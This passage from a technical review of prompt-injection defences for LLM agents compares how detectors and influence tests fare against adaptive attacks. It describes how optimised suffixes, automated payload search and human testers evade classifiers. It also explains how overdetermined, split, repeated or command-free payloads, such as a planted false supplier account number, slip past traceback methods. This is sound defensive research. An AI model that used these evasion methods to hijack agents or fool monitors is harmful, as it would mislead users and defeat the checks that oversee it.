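Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences, three of which were detectors: Protect AI's classifier, a model prompted to answer yes or no, and a perplexity filter. The other five changed the agent's prompt, paraphrased the untrusted text or fine-tuned the agent's model. In each of the 100 test cases, a tool result contained an instruction either to do direct harm, such as making a payment, or to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker had full access to both the agent and the defence. For each case, a program added a string of tokens to the injected instruction and optimised the string for about half an hour on one GPU.

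Protect AI's classifier detected 61% of the original injections, but after optimisation it detected 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. The perplexity filter detected 65% of ordinary optimised strings, which tend to be gibberish, but only 1% of those optimised with a method that produces more fluent text. Against every defence, more than half of the attacks made the agent call the attacker's tool. The Llama agent had followed only 9% of the original injections even with no defence, so the optimised strings both overcame the defences and made that agent more likely to follow the injections.

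The attack's strings generally worked best against the defence they were built for, so an attacker who guessed the wrong detector would lose some of the advantage. Longer contexts also made optimisation harder. In 16 AgentDojo cases, where the context was almost four times as long on average, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases against the prompted detector and in 56% against no defence. The strings mainly controlled the agent's next action, and they raised the success rate of data theft much less when it required a second action. An attacker who targets a note may face a similar difficulty, because the note has to contain the false claim and an agent has to act on it in a later task.

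Jia and colleagues used the same kind of attack against Attention Tracker, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They did not use it against PromptGuard, because that detector's main failing was false alarms. They tested question answering and language tasks, but no tool calls. At first the program could change only the words that separated the clean data from the injected prompt. This raised the share of attacks the detector missed from zero to 66% on the language tasks, and from 69% to 100% on the multiple-choice questions. Every text that evaded the detector also produced the attacker's answer.

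When the program could also alter the injected instruction, Attention Tracker missed 96% of the attacks on the language tasks. The changes made the text appear to contain no clear instruction. The samples were small, with 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other, but the effect is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Automated search and human testers

Gradient attacks need a model's parameters, and Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text because a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Their study of twelve defences relied more on methods that work with whole passages. Three of the defences changed the prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, and four were detectors. The other two, DataSentinel and the influence test MELON, depend on a check whose details are meant to stay secret from the attacker. For each defence,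 they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Two prompting defences that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones, and the rate for a model trained to resist attacks rose from 2% to 96%.

The four detectors faced attacks from an automated search and from human testers. In the search, a language model proposes new payloads, and a program plants each one in an AgentDojo task and runs the agent. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of promising payloads and shows some of them to the first model, with their scores, the agent's output, and the detector's verdict and confidence. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The table gives the results for two of the four agent models. Success means the agent carried out the attacker's tool calls.

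| Detector | Agent model | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
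| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| Model Armor (Google) | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the fixed attack on Gemini, so the search had little to evade. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely and would have looked effective if testing had ended there, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard did lower the search's success rate and more than triple the number of queries it needed. However, the agent completed only about half as many user tasks as it did without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would last if developers tuned the detectors to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

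The table's median makes the attack look slightly more effective than it was because it leaves out scenarios where the search found nothing. The Protect AI figures also exclude some attacks that failed because the detector had redacted the secret the attacker wanted.

Many of the successful payloads looked harmless and did not openly tell the agent to abandon the user's request. One presented the attacker's action as a step that company policy required. A classifier that flagged every such sentence would also flag much ordinary office correspondence.

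In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, but they did not know whether a defence was running. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The share of successful submissions was sometimes higher with a detector than without one. For an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 24% with PromptGuard and 9% without a detector. The detector can hardly have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how hard they tried.

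Combining detectors probably helps less than their individual miss rates suggest. If two detectors each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But detectors trained on similar collections of attacks are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and an adaptive attacker can optimise against both detectors at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several guardrails, but their main results list each detector separately, so it is hard to tell how much extra effort a combination requires from the attacker. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested only single defences and expected combinations to be stronger.

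### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. In the tests of defences, a user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation containing a payload designed to make the model copy the user's passport number into the event. The attacker did not know the number or the earlier conversation, so one payload had to work across many conversations. The researchers built payloads with three automated methods and tested each on 500 conversations that had not been used to build the payloads.

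They did this twice for each defence, first with payloads built against the undefended model and then with payloads built against the defended one. Four of the eight defences classified text. The table shows the most successful attack of each kind, counting only attempts in which the model leaked the number and the check missed it.

| Check | What it examines | Payload built without the check | Payload built against the check |
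|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The untrusted text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The untrusted text and the model's response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | The untrusted text and the model's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | The user's request and the model's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two checks did better against payloads designed to beat them than against payloads designed without them. Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search such a noisy signal that it fails to find payloads that exist. Such payloads do exist for the retrieved-data classifier, since the best of those built without it got through in 68% of conversations. An adaptive attack may therefore fail more because the search was weak than because the detector was strong, so a developer should go by the higher of the two attack success rates.

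The user-instruction classifier remained effective against all three methods. It never receives the untrusted text, so an attacker cannot address it directly or disguise the payload from it. It compares the user's request with the model's proposed action, which makes it more a judge model than a detector. When the user wants a summary and the model is about to write a passport number into a calendar, the action is implausible whatever the invitation said.

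Its success depends on how visible the mismatch is. In the supplier example, a note with an account number plausibly answers the employee's request whether or not the number is correct, so a check given only the request and the note would presumably pass the note either way.

The same researchers tested Attention Tracker on Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, using attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. At one threshold, it caught 87% of the payloads ending in random tokens and 69% of those written in ordinary language, while flagging up to 10% of clean emails. At a stricter threshold, it had trouble detecting the ordinary-language payloads. Natural phrasing therefore made the shift in attention harder to see.

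### Detectors that resisted adaptive attacks

The strongest evidence that detectors can resist evasion comes from tests of PIShield, which applies a linear classifier to a model's internal features. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent's model, the model that supplies the features, and the classifier. They ran a gradient attack, optimized both to hijack the agent and to evade PIShield, for 100 steps on 100 samples from each of four benchmarks. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks on one benchmark and none on the other three.

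Evading PIShield and getting the model to obey an injected instruction may be inherently contradictory aims. PIShield looks for signs that the model has recognised an instruction, and the model probably has to recognise an injected instruction to obey it. Changes that make the model more likely to obey would then also make the text easier to detect.

A conflict between stealth and effectiveness is plausible for this kind of detector, but one failed gradient attack is limited support for it. The gradient attacks on Attention Tracker and Protect AI's classifier were both stealthy and effective enough for the attacker. Zou and colleagues also did not try human testers or a search over whole passages, the two methods that worked best in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Even if the conflict exists, an attacker who needs only a false statement in a note could get around PIShield, because the untrusted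 text may not have to contain an instruction.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues report that PromptArmor also withstood adaptive attacks designed to circumvent it. A large prompted model has an advantage over a small classifier because it can compare the suspicious passage with the user's task and flag a request that does not belong, even if the wording looks harmless. An attacker would therefore try to make the payload fit the task.

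The tests differ in how much the attacker knew and how long the search ran, as the following comparison shows.

| Tested by | Detector | What the attacker could use | Search effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan, Fang and colleagues | Protect AI's classifier | Full access to agent and detector | Up to 500 gradient steps per case | Detection fell from 61% to 1% or 10% |
| Jia and colleagues | Attention Tracker | Full access to model and detector | Gradient attack on each case | Missed attacks rose to 96% and 100% |
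| Nasr and colleagues | Four trained classifiers | Agent's output, detector's verdict and confidence | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Attack succeeded in 49% to 99% of scenarios, depending on detector and agent |
| Shi, Lin and colleagues | User-instruction classifier | Responses of the defended model, with probabilities for two of the three methods | 270 to about 50,000 queries for the best payload of each method | Attack succeeded in at most 3% of conversations |
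| Zou and colleagues | PIShield | Full access to both models and the classifier | 100 gradient steps per case | Detector missed at most 2% |

A step of the gradient attack is not comparable to a single query, because the original attack evaluates 512 candidate strings at every step. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 50,000 evaluations. The kind of search seems to matter more than its length. Nasr and colleagues usually needed fewer than a hundred queries, because each one tested a complete passage that a capable language model had revised in light of earlier failures.

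The comparison also depends on who did the testing. PIShield, PromptArmor and the user-instruction classifier survived adaptive tests run by their own developers. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own work. Still, a developer whose first attack fails has less reason than an outsider to keep trying.

### Newer models and newer tests

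Since these studies, agents' models have become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 existing automated attacks no longer succeeded on newly released frontier models, although people still found injections that worked. The paper introduces a stronger automated attacker, a swarm of agents that share notes as they search for payloads. The swarm's strongest configurations succeeded even against the most robust models, and more capable models were better at coordinating the search.

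These results concern the agents' own resistance, without a separate detector, but they affect how to interpret detector tests. An outdated automated attack will make any system look safe. Most research groups also keep their attack code private for fear of misuse, so others cannot easily test whether an old attack still works on a new model.

Evaluations of detectors have also become more demanding. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests detection on several views of each web page, since an attack that is visible in one view may go unnoticed in another. In an adaptive version, which starts from an injection that failed, a critic model reviews the agent's run and another model uses the review to revise the injection. This version also searches across different strategies, because repeatedly revising one payload tends to produce similar ones. *BASIS* (2026) tests a detector that reads attention patterns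 against two attacks, each of which tries both to make the model comply and to evade detection. One uses gradients, and the other evolves injections in natural language. The attacker's goal is to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is easy to score but very different from slipping a false statement into a note.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines whether detectors based on internal signals respond to the presence of an injection or to its effect on the model. It reports results separately for successful and failed attacks. Of the 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Responses that merely quote, translate or warn about the injection do not count as successes. A signal that is equally strong for successful and failed attacks cannot serve as an influence test, because it shows that the text contains an attack but not whether the attack changed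 the output.

### What detectors still stop

Many attackers copy a known template onto a web page without optimising it and wait for an agent to read it. Detectors can work well against such attacks. PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard template from 30% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 stopped all four fixed attack styles it faced, and the agent completed more of its users' tasks than before. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

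Detectors may also deter a somewhat more capable attacker by raising the number of attempts needed. An attacker can easily make forty-six queries in a laboratory, but sending forty-six suspicious emails to the same company might attract attention. This protection is weaker when the detector is public. An attacker can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's classifier, test payloads privately against it with a similar agent, and send only the one that passed.

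## Payloads that repeat a trusted claim or split an instruction

Attackers evade a detector by changing the payload's wording. An influence test compares what the agent writes with and without a text, so its result also depends on the rest of the context. An attacker can therefore lower a payload's score without disguising it, by ensuring that other text supports the same output. This creates *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

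### A number that two sources supply

Suppose the vendor record contains the new supplier's account number, and the supplier's web page gives the same number. The agent reads both and writes the account line in its note. The table shows assumed probabilities that the model writes this line.

| Sources in the context | Probability of the account line |
|---|---|
| Record and page | 0.95 |
| Record only | 0.93 |
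| Page only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

The last figure is above zero because, say, an old email contains a garbled copy of the number.

Removing the page lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, so the page's leave-one-out score is 0.02. (CausalArmor's logarithmic version gives almost the same figure.) Removing the record instead lowers the probability to 0.90, so the record scores 0.05. Both scores are small and add up to only 0.07, but removing both sources lowers the probability by 0.93.

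The Shapley value averages each source's contribution over the orders in which the sources could be added. If the page comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, a gain of 0.88. If it comes after the record, it adds 0.02, so its average is 0.45. The record adds 0.91 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, for an average of 0.48. The two Shapley values add up to the total increase of 0.93.

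In the earlier version of this example, where the record had no account number, leave-one-out gave the page a very high score. The page could have the same words in both versions.

What the model learned in training can also be a sufficient cause. In their TracLLM study, Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by computing the output's probability with no context. A model is unlikely to know a small supplier's account number, but it may well know a famous company's address. A note with that address could be overdetermined even if only one text in the context gave it.

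### Whether "not influenced" is wrong

Leave-one-out applies what lawyers call the *but-for test*, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Without the page, the agent would almost certainly have written the same account line, so the page doesn't count as a cause. A well-known weakness of the test is that it can rule out every cause of an outcome. If two fires reach a house together and each is large enough to destroy it, neither counts as a cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

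The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *actual causation* that avoids this result. They describe a situation with variables and equations, and let the analyst change some other variables before asking whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. In the supplier example, the analyst would set the record to "absent". The account line then depends on the page, because the agent writes it when the page is present and almost never otherwise. Halpern and Pearl's original definition therefore counts the page as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the record.

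Halpern later revised the definition so that the analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under the revised definition, the record and the page together are the cause. Both versions deal with definite outcomes, so applying them here means treating 0.90 as a yes and 0.02 as a no.

In either version, the page helped cause the note, so the verdict "not influenced" is wrong if it means that the page played no part. The verdict could also mean that the agent would have written the same line without the page, which is true and may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the line is safe to use. A label such as "not needed" would describe the measurement more accurately.

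The four probabilities also don't show which source the model used. It may have copied the digits from the page and would have taken them from the record only if the page had lacked them. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by adding variables for the intermediate steps, such as where the digits came from. A test that only deletes texts and checks the output has no such variables, so it can fail to distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Attention weights might help to tell the two apart if they track where the model gets its digits.

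### What an attacker could gain

A page that repeats a correct account number does no harm at first, so an attacker would have to profit from it later. The simplest way is to build a good reputation for the page. If the developer uses past verdicts to decide which websites need close checking, the page could earn that reputation by copying facts already in the record, and the attacker could change the number afterwards. The test cleared the page for only one line of one note, so its verdict is weak evidence about the page's later content.

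The attacker could also wait for the trusted record to become unavailable. The vendor database might be offline when the agent next updates the file, or the agent's software might drop the record to save space in the context. The page would then almost entirely determine the account line, and its earlier leave-one-out score of 0.02 did not indicate this risk.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, looked for similar hidden influence on tool calls. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, each with eight removable pieces of evidence. They labelled every piece separately for the choice of tool and for two of the tool's arguments. Evidence was valid if its source had authority over that choice and it supported the right answer, and invalid if its source lacked that authority and it supported a different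 answer.

Four open models then chose actions in three versions of the context. One version was complete, one left out one valid piece of evidence, and one left out that piece and all the invalid evidence. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the complete context, wrong without the valid piece, and right again when the invalid evidence was also removed. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% across models.

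In one of these cases, a user authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags with the complete context, four when the authorisation was removed, and two again when the preference was removed as well. Deleting only the preference would presumably have changed nothing, so a leave-one-out test would not have flagged it.

Liao and colleagues also scored every subset of the eight pieces and measured how much of the interaction between them involved invalid evidence. This share, averaged over partial contexts, was slightly higher than with randomly shuffled labels. The excess disappeared near the complete context. It also disappeared when they compared the invalid evidence with other evidence that competed in the same role, so the effect may come from competition between answers and have little to do with authority.

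In all these cases, the hidden evidence contradicted the valid evidence. In a separate experiment that came closer to overdetermination, Liao and colleagues added one statement, marked as untrusted, to a context that already contained all the valid evidence. The model's support for the right answer fell by 1.10 on a log-odds scale when the statement contradicted that answer, but the average change was only −0.05 when the statement agreed with it. Leave-one-out therefore has very little effect to measure when a statement is redundant.

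The 2.4% rate comes from tasks designed to expose the problem, so it doesn't predict how often real agents would fail. Some labels are also debatable. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample, and their consensus matched the original labels 79% of the time. The outputs were tool choices and argument values. The same kind of masking seems likely when an agent writes a note, because it also has to choose between conflicting sources.

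A third possible gain is false corroboration. An agent that finds the same number in two places may write that the supplier's website confirms the record. This makes the line look better supported than it is, because the website's owner may have copied the number. This is more dangerous when the attacker controls several pages that all repeat a false number.

A developer might respond by looking for suspicious agreement between documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that does this for question answering. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the probability that the model starts to give an answer. If the same influential words recur in several documents and pass a second check, it raises an alarm.

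With balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets of documents and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones. Chen and colleagues then selected 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, and the false-alarm rate on these rose to 39%. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because honest sources also agree with one another. For example, a supplier's invoice, website and vendor record should all give the same account number. To tell honest agreement from planted agreement, a developer would need to know whether the sources are independent, which influence scores don't show.

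### Five copies of one instruction

An attacker who can plant several texts doesn't need a trusted source to agree with the payload, because copies of the payload make one another redundant. This redundancy badly affects leave-one-out in the main comparison in the AttnTrace study. Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, divided each document into 100-word passages, and used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table gives the range of results over three sets of documents.

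| Method | Share of named passages that were malicious | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| Plain average of attention weights | 72–81% | 2–3 |
| Each passage scored alone | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out did better than a random choice, which would have been right roughly 3% to 5% of the time, but about four out of five passages it picked were not planted. When it removed one copy of the instruction, the other four still produced the wrong answer, so the remaining differences in probability were mostly noise. It was also slow because it had to run the model once for every passage. The results were similar when the planted passages contained false information instead of an instruction, with leave-one-out right 24% to 34% of the time and AttnTrace 89% to 96%.

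Scoring each passage alone means giving the model only that passage and measuring the probability of the answer. This took a few seconds and worked almost as well as AttnTrace, because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer. In the supplier example, this method would give the page a score of 0.90, but the record would score slightly higher.

Whether repeating a payload helps it evade a test depends on how the test divides up the context. CausalArmor treats each tool result as one text, so copying a payload five times on the same page would not help. The copies would have to be in different tool results, such as a web page and a separate price list. If the agent read both, each would probably score close to zero. As long as the user's request scored higher, CausalArmor would clear both texts, even though together they decided the output.

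### Why attention disperses

Copies also cause trouble for methods based on attention, though much less. The weights in an attention head add up to one, so several tokens that attract attention for the same reason have to share it. Wang and colleagues call this *attention dispersion* and derive a limit on how large any one share can be. If m tokens could each lead the model to the output, the largest weight among them is at most

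1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the largest difference between the raw attention scores of those tokens, before the head converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If all the scores are equal, Δ is zero and the limit is 1/m, so five equally attractive tokens can get at most 0.2 each. If the best score is ahead of the lowest by 1, the limit rises to 0.40.

Similar tokens tend to have similar raw scores. Wang and colleagues show that Δ has an upper limit, which shrinks as the model's internal representations of the tokens become more alike. Copies of an instruction have nearly identical representations, so the limit on the attention they receive is also low. To test this prediction, they planted increasing numbers of passages that supported the same false answer, replacing an equal number of clean passages each time to keep the length constant. The largest attention weight on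 a planted token fell steadily.

AttnTrace reduces the problem by using random subsets of the passages, by default 30 subsets with 40% of the passages in each. If there are five copies, a copy that lands in a subset shares it with 1.6 others on average, compared with four in the full context. If the copies divided all the attention equally, a copy's average share when present would rise from 0.20 to 0.46. In the real measurements, planted passages also stood out more clearly from clean ones after subsampling. Precision was lower with very small subsets, levelled off as they grew, and fell again as they approached the full context.

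For the supplier's note, AttnTrace would presumably rank both the record and the page near the top. This ranking would fairly describe where the account line came from and be more informative than two scores near zero. The developer would still have to decide whether it matters that an untrusted page agrees with a trusted record.

### Instructions split among harmless texts

Instead of repeating a payload, an attacker can split it among several texts so that no piece works alone. The pieces might look harmless to a detector that checks each text separately. They have a different effect on influence tests, which the table shows for three arrangements. For the table, we assume that the model always produces the output when it has enough of the pieces and never does otherwise.

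| Arrangement | Leave-one-out score of each text | Score of each text alone | Shapley value of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two texts, both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two halves of a payload, two copies of each | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Splitting a payload makes it easier for leave-one-out to catch, because removing any one piece removes the whole effect. It defeats methods that score each text alone, because a single piece does nothing by itself. Splitting a payload and repeating each piece defeats both kinds of method, because removing one piece leaves a spare copy in place and each piece still does nothing alone. Only a method that evaluates combinations of texts attributes any influence to these pieces.

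Wang and colleagues' proof that TracLLM will find the responsible texts covers the first two arrangements. It assumes that either any one text is enough or all are necessary, and that the investigator asks for at least as many texts as there are responsible ones. In the third arrangement, TracLLM could miss a text. If its search placed three of the four texts in one group, that group would contain a complete payload, so the fourth text would add nothing to any combination of groups and TracLLM might discard it.

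Wang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which they split an instruction across two neighbouring passages and inserted it up to five times. They reported only averages that also covered whole instructions, so the effect of this arrangement alone is unclear. No single scoring method was best in every setting. Using each text's highest score from several methods worked about as well as the best method in each setting, or better.

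In another test, the payload was two texts inserted at random places. One stated somebody's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to ignore the question and answer with that phrase. GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer in 65% of cases. Scoring each text alone found only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in the later AttnTrace study and found that AttnTrace identified 98% in about 21 seconds, compared with more than six minutes for TracLLM. They attribute this to the model attending to all of the preceding text at once as it writes each token, so the attention weights already reflect the combined effect of the pieces.

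Wang and colleagues also tested payloads split into four pieces. Two pieces contained the halves of an instruction, and the other two told the model to join the halves and carry out the result. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, it found 77% to 87% of the pieces. When it flagged ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the flagged passages contained no piece of the payload.

These attacks worked only under favourable conditions. Current models resisted the four-piece payloads so well that Wang and colleagues removed the user's instruction before testing the traceback. The piece that told the model to assemble the instruction and follow it may have triggered this resistance, because developers train models to refuse such orders from untrusted text.

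### Conclusions that the model draws itself

A split payload can consist entirely of statements, with no instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, divide a false claim into statements and leave the model to draw the conclusion. In their example, the question is who won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage says that Argentina won a different competition, and another says that the same country won both that competition and the World Cup. Neither passage says that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both can infer it.

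The knowledge base usually contains the correct answer too, so the attack adds optimised endings that make the planted passages seem more authoritative. The attacker needs only to plant passages and query the model through its public interface. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 80% on question answering. The attack remained effective when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by four to one. On one dataset, it succeeded in 72% of cases against a filter that checks for unusual attention patterns, while earlier attacks succeeded in at most 17%.

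Larger models, which usually reason better, were more vulnerable to InceptionRAG, even though current models mostly resisted the four-piece payloads. This is probably because InceptionRAG relies on combining facts from several documents, an ability that developers want to improve. Training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text doesn't help against InceptionRAG because its text contains no commands.

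The same approach could put a false account number in a note. One page might give the attacker's account number as that of the supplier's sister company, and another might say that the two companies share their banking. An agent could then write the attacker's number on the supplier's account line, even though no page gave it as the supplier's. This has not been tested on notes, and a trusted record with the right number might prevent the error.

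InceptionRAG evaded filters that examine passages one at a time, and influence tests might do better. If the false answer depends on both passages, removing either one should restore the right answer, so leave-one-out should give both a high score. But each passage would look like an ordinary statement of fact on its own, so an investigator would have to read the highest-ranked passages together to see how they produced the error.

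Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called HODOR, which isolates the documents from one another so that the model cannot combine them. This removes the mechanism behind the attack, but it would presumably also prevent legitimate inferences across documents, which many questions require. For example, an agent that reads the vendor record and the supplier's website separately might not notice that they give different account numbers.

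### Conflicting results for RAGOrigin

Traceback methods for question-answering systems often score each passage separately, and the results for one of them seem contradictory. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, introduced RAGOrigin, which searches a knowledge base for the passages behind a wrong answer. It averages three scores for each passage, after converting them to a common scale:

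- the passage's similarity to the question, according to the system that retrieves passages
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage
- how probable the wrong answer is when the model reads only that passage

RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two clusters by their average score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as malicious, so it needs no preset threshold.

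Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Across nine attacks, it found almost all of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. It took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight GPUs. But when Wang and colleagues tried RAGOrigin on their four-piece payloads, it found only 28% to 37% of the pieces, while AttnTrace found more than twice as many.

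The two results are compatible because a multi-hop question is different from a split payload. In the standard attacks on HotpotQA, the question may require several facts, but each planted passage can produce the false answer on its own, so RAGOrigin's third score works well. When Wang and colleagues ran RAGOrigin on such attacks, it was about as accurate as AttnTrace or slightly better, and about twice as fast. But one piece of a split payload barely changes the probability of the wrong answer, so the third score has little to measure.

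RAGOrigin's other two scores could still expose a split payload if its pieces resemble the question. They often have to, because a passage in a large knowledge base can affect the answer only if the system retrieves it. InceptionRAG, for example, puts the question at the start of its planted passages. The pieces in Wang and colleagues' test were already in the context, at random positions, and did not need to resemble the question. RAGOrigin may therefore work better on payloads that the system must first retrieve than on those in a document the agent was going to read anyway, such as the supplier's web page.

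### Removing texts in groups

Repeated and split payloads both exploit tests that treat texts separately, so an obvious remedy is to remove several texts at once. For the supplier's note, the developer can group the texts by trust and run the model with all the texts, with only the trusted ones, with only the untrusted ones, and with neither. These four contexts are the rows of the first table in this section. The page adds 0.02 to the probability when the record is present and 0.88 when it is absent. The agent therefore didn't need the page, but the page would have been enough without the record.

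A large gap between these two figures indicates overdetermination but not necessarily an attack, since an honest page that agreed with the record would produce the same gap. Removing all the untrusted texts together would also expose five copies of a false number, or a number split between two pages, as long as the trusted texts don't support that number. This takes only four evaluations, however many texts there are. It doesn't identify the text responsible, and it works only if the developer has classified the sources correctly.

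Finding the responsible texts takes much more computation. An agent's context may contain hundreds of passages after a long task, and even 200 passages form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Liao and colleagues could score all 256 subsets of eight pieces of evidence. For tasks with 12 or 16 pieces, they considered only subsets of up to three and used the results for single pieces and pairs to choose eight pieces to examine fully. With 16 pieces, this method took 193 evaluations instead of the 697 needed for all subsets of up to three, and it kept 88% of the invalid evidence.

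It takes less computation to let a traceback method suggest a group of texts and then remove that group. Wang and colleagues planted three copies of an instruction, removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, and ran the model again. The attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%. If an attacker has planted more copies than TracLLM looks for, it can remove the texts it has found and search again if the model still gives the same answer. With ten copies, it needed 2.11 searches on average, and the success rate fell from 79% to 1%. At the usual speed for those documents, this would take about 14 minutes per answer.

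It is less clear when to stop removing texts for a note than for a wrong answer. In forensic work, the investigator knows the answer is false and can remove texts until it disappears. If the account line is correct, the same procedure will remove both the vendor record and the page and list both as responsible. A developer could avoid this by keeping trusted records in the context and removing only untrusted texts, but the page would then score 0.02 again.

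Removing a large part of the context can also change a note for reasons unrelated to the payload. Without the supplier's website, for example, the agent would have no delivery terms to write down. Wang and colleagues suggest breaking long outputs into separate factual statements and tracing each one. This would test the account line separately, but each additional statement would require another trace. AttnTrace takes roughly 20 to 40 seconds per answer on long documents, so a note with ten statements would take between three and seven minutes unless the developer ran the traces in parallel.

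## Payloads that pass as part of the user's task

Copied and split payloads exploit the other texts in the agent's context, but an attacker can also exploit the user's request. If the attacker's goal resembles a step the task might need, the payload doesn't have to order the agent to take it. It can mention a website, a contact or a figure and rely on the agent to follow it up to help the user. The resulting action depends on information from untrusted text, but so do many legitimate actions, and a test that looks for the effect of commands has little to detect.

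### How a payload can do without commands

AttriGuard is most exposed to these payloads because its second run uses a rewritten text that weakens the commands but keeps the facts. Suppose an employee asks an agent to research a new supplier, and an attacker wants the agent to open a particular website. The table gives invented probabilities that the agent opens the website. The control effect is the difference between their logarithms.

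| Payload | Probability with the original text | Probability with the rewritten text | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to open the site | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| A remark that the site has more about the supplier | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The remark works on the agent less often than the order does, but rewriting hardly weakens it because it contains no command. Either payload gets past AttriGuard only if the agent chooses the site in both runs. If the runs are independent, this happens in about 2% of attempts with the order (0.90 × 0.02) and in 30% with the remark (0.60 × 0.50).

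MELON should miss the remark too. Its second run leaves out the employee's task, and without that task the agent has no reason to look for more information about the supplier.

Leave-one-out, by contrast, would give the remark a high score, because deleting it also deletes the site's address, and the agent could hardly open the site without that. But CausalArmor would probably not run the test on this action, because Kim and colleagues do not count searching and reading among the privileged actions it guards. A developer can extend the list, but testing every visit would flag a lot of ordinary browsing, because an agent that browses the web gets most addresses from pages it has already read.

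### AttriGuard's results on fixed attacks

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four attack templates and four agent models, and none of the attacks succeeded. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 16.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard had little effect on ordinary work in most settings, but the share of travel tasks that Llama completed fell by roughly 20%. Some of those tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and at each call a harmless difference between the two runs can look like an attack.

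Of the benchmark's 944 attack cases, He and colleagues removed 62. In these, either the attack ended in text without a tool call, or the user had explicitly left the decision to content that an attacker could alter.

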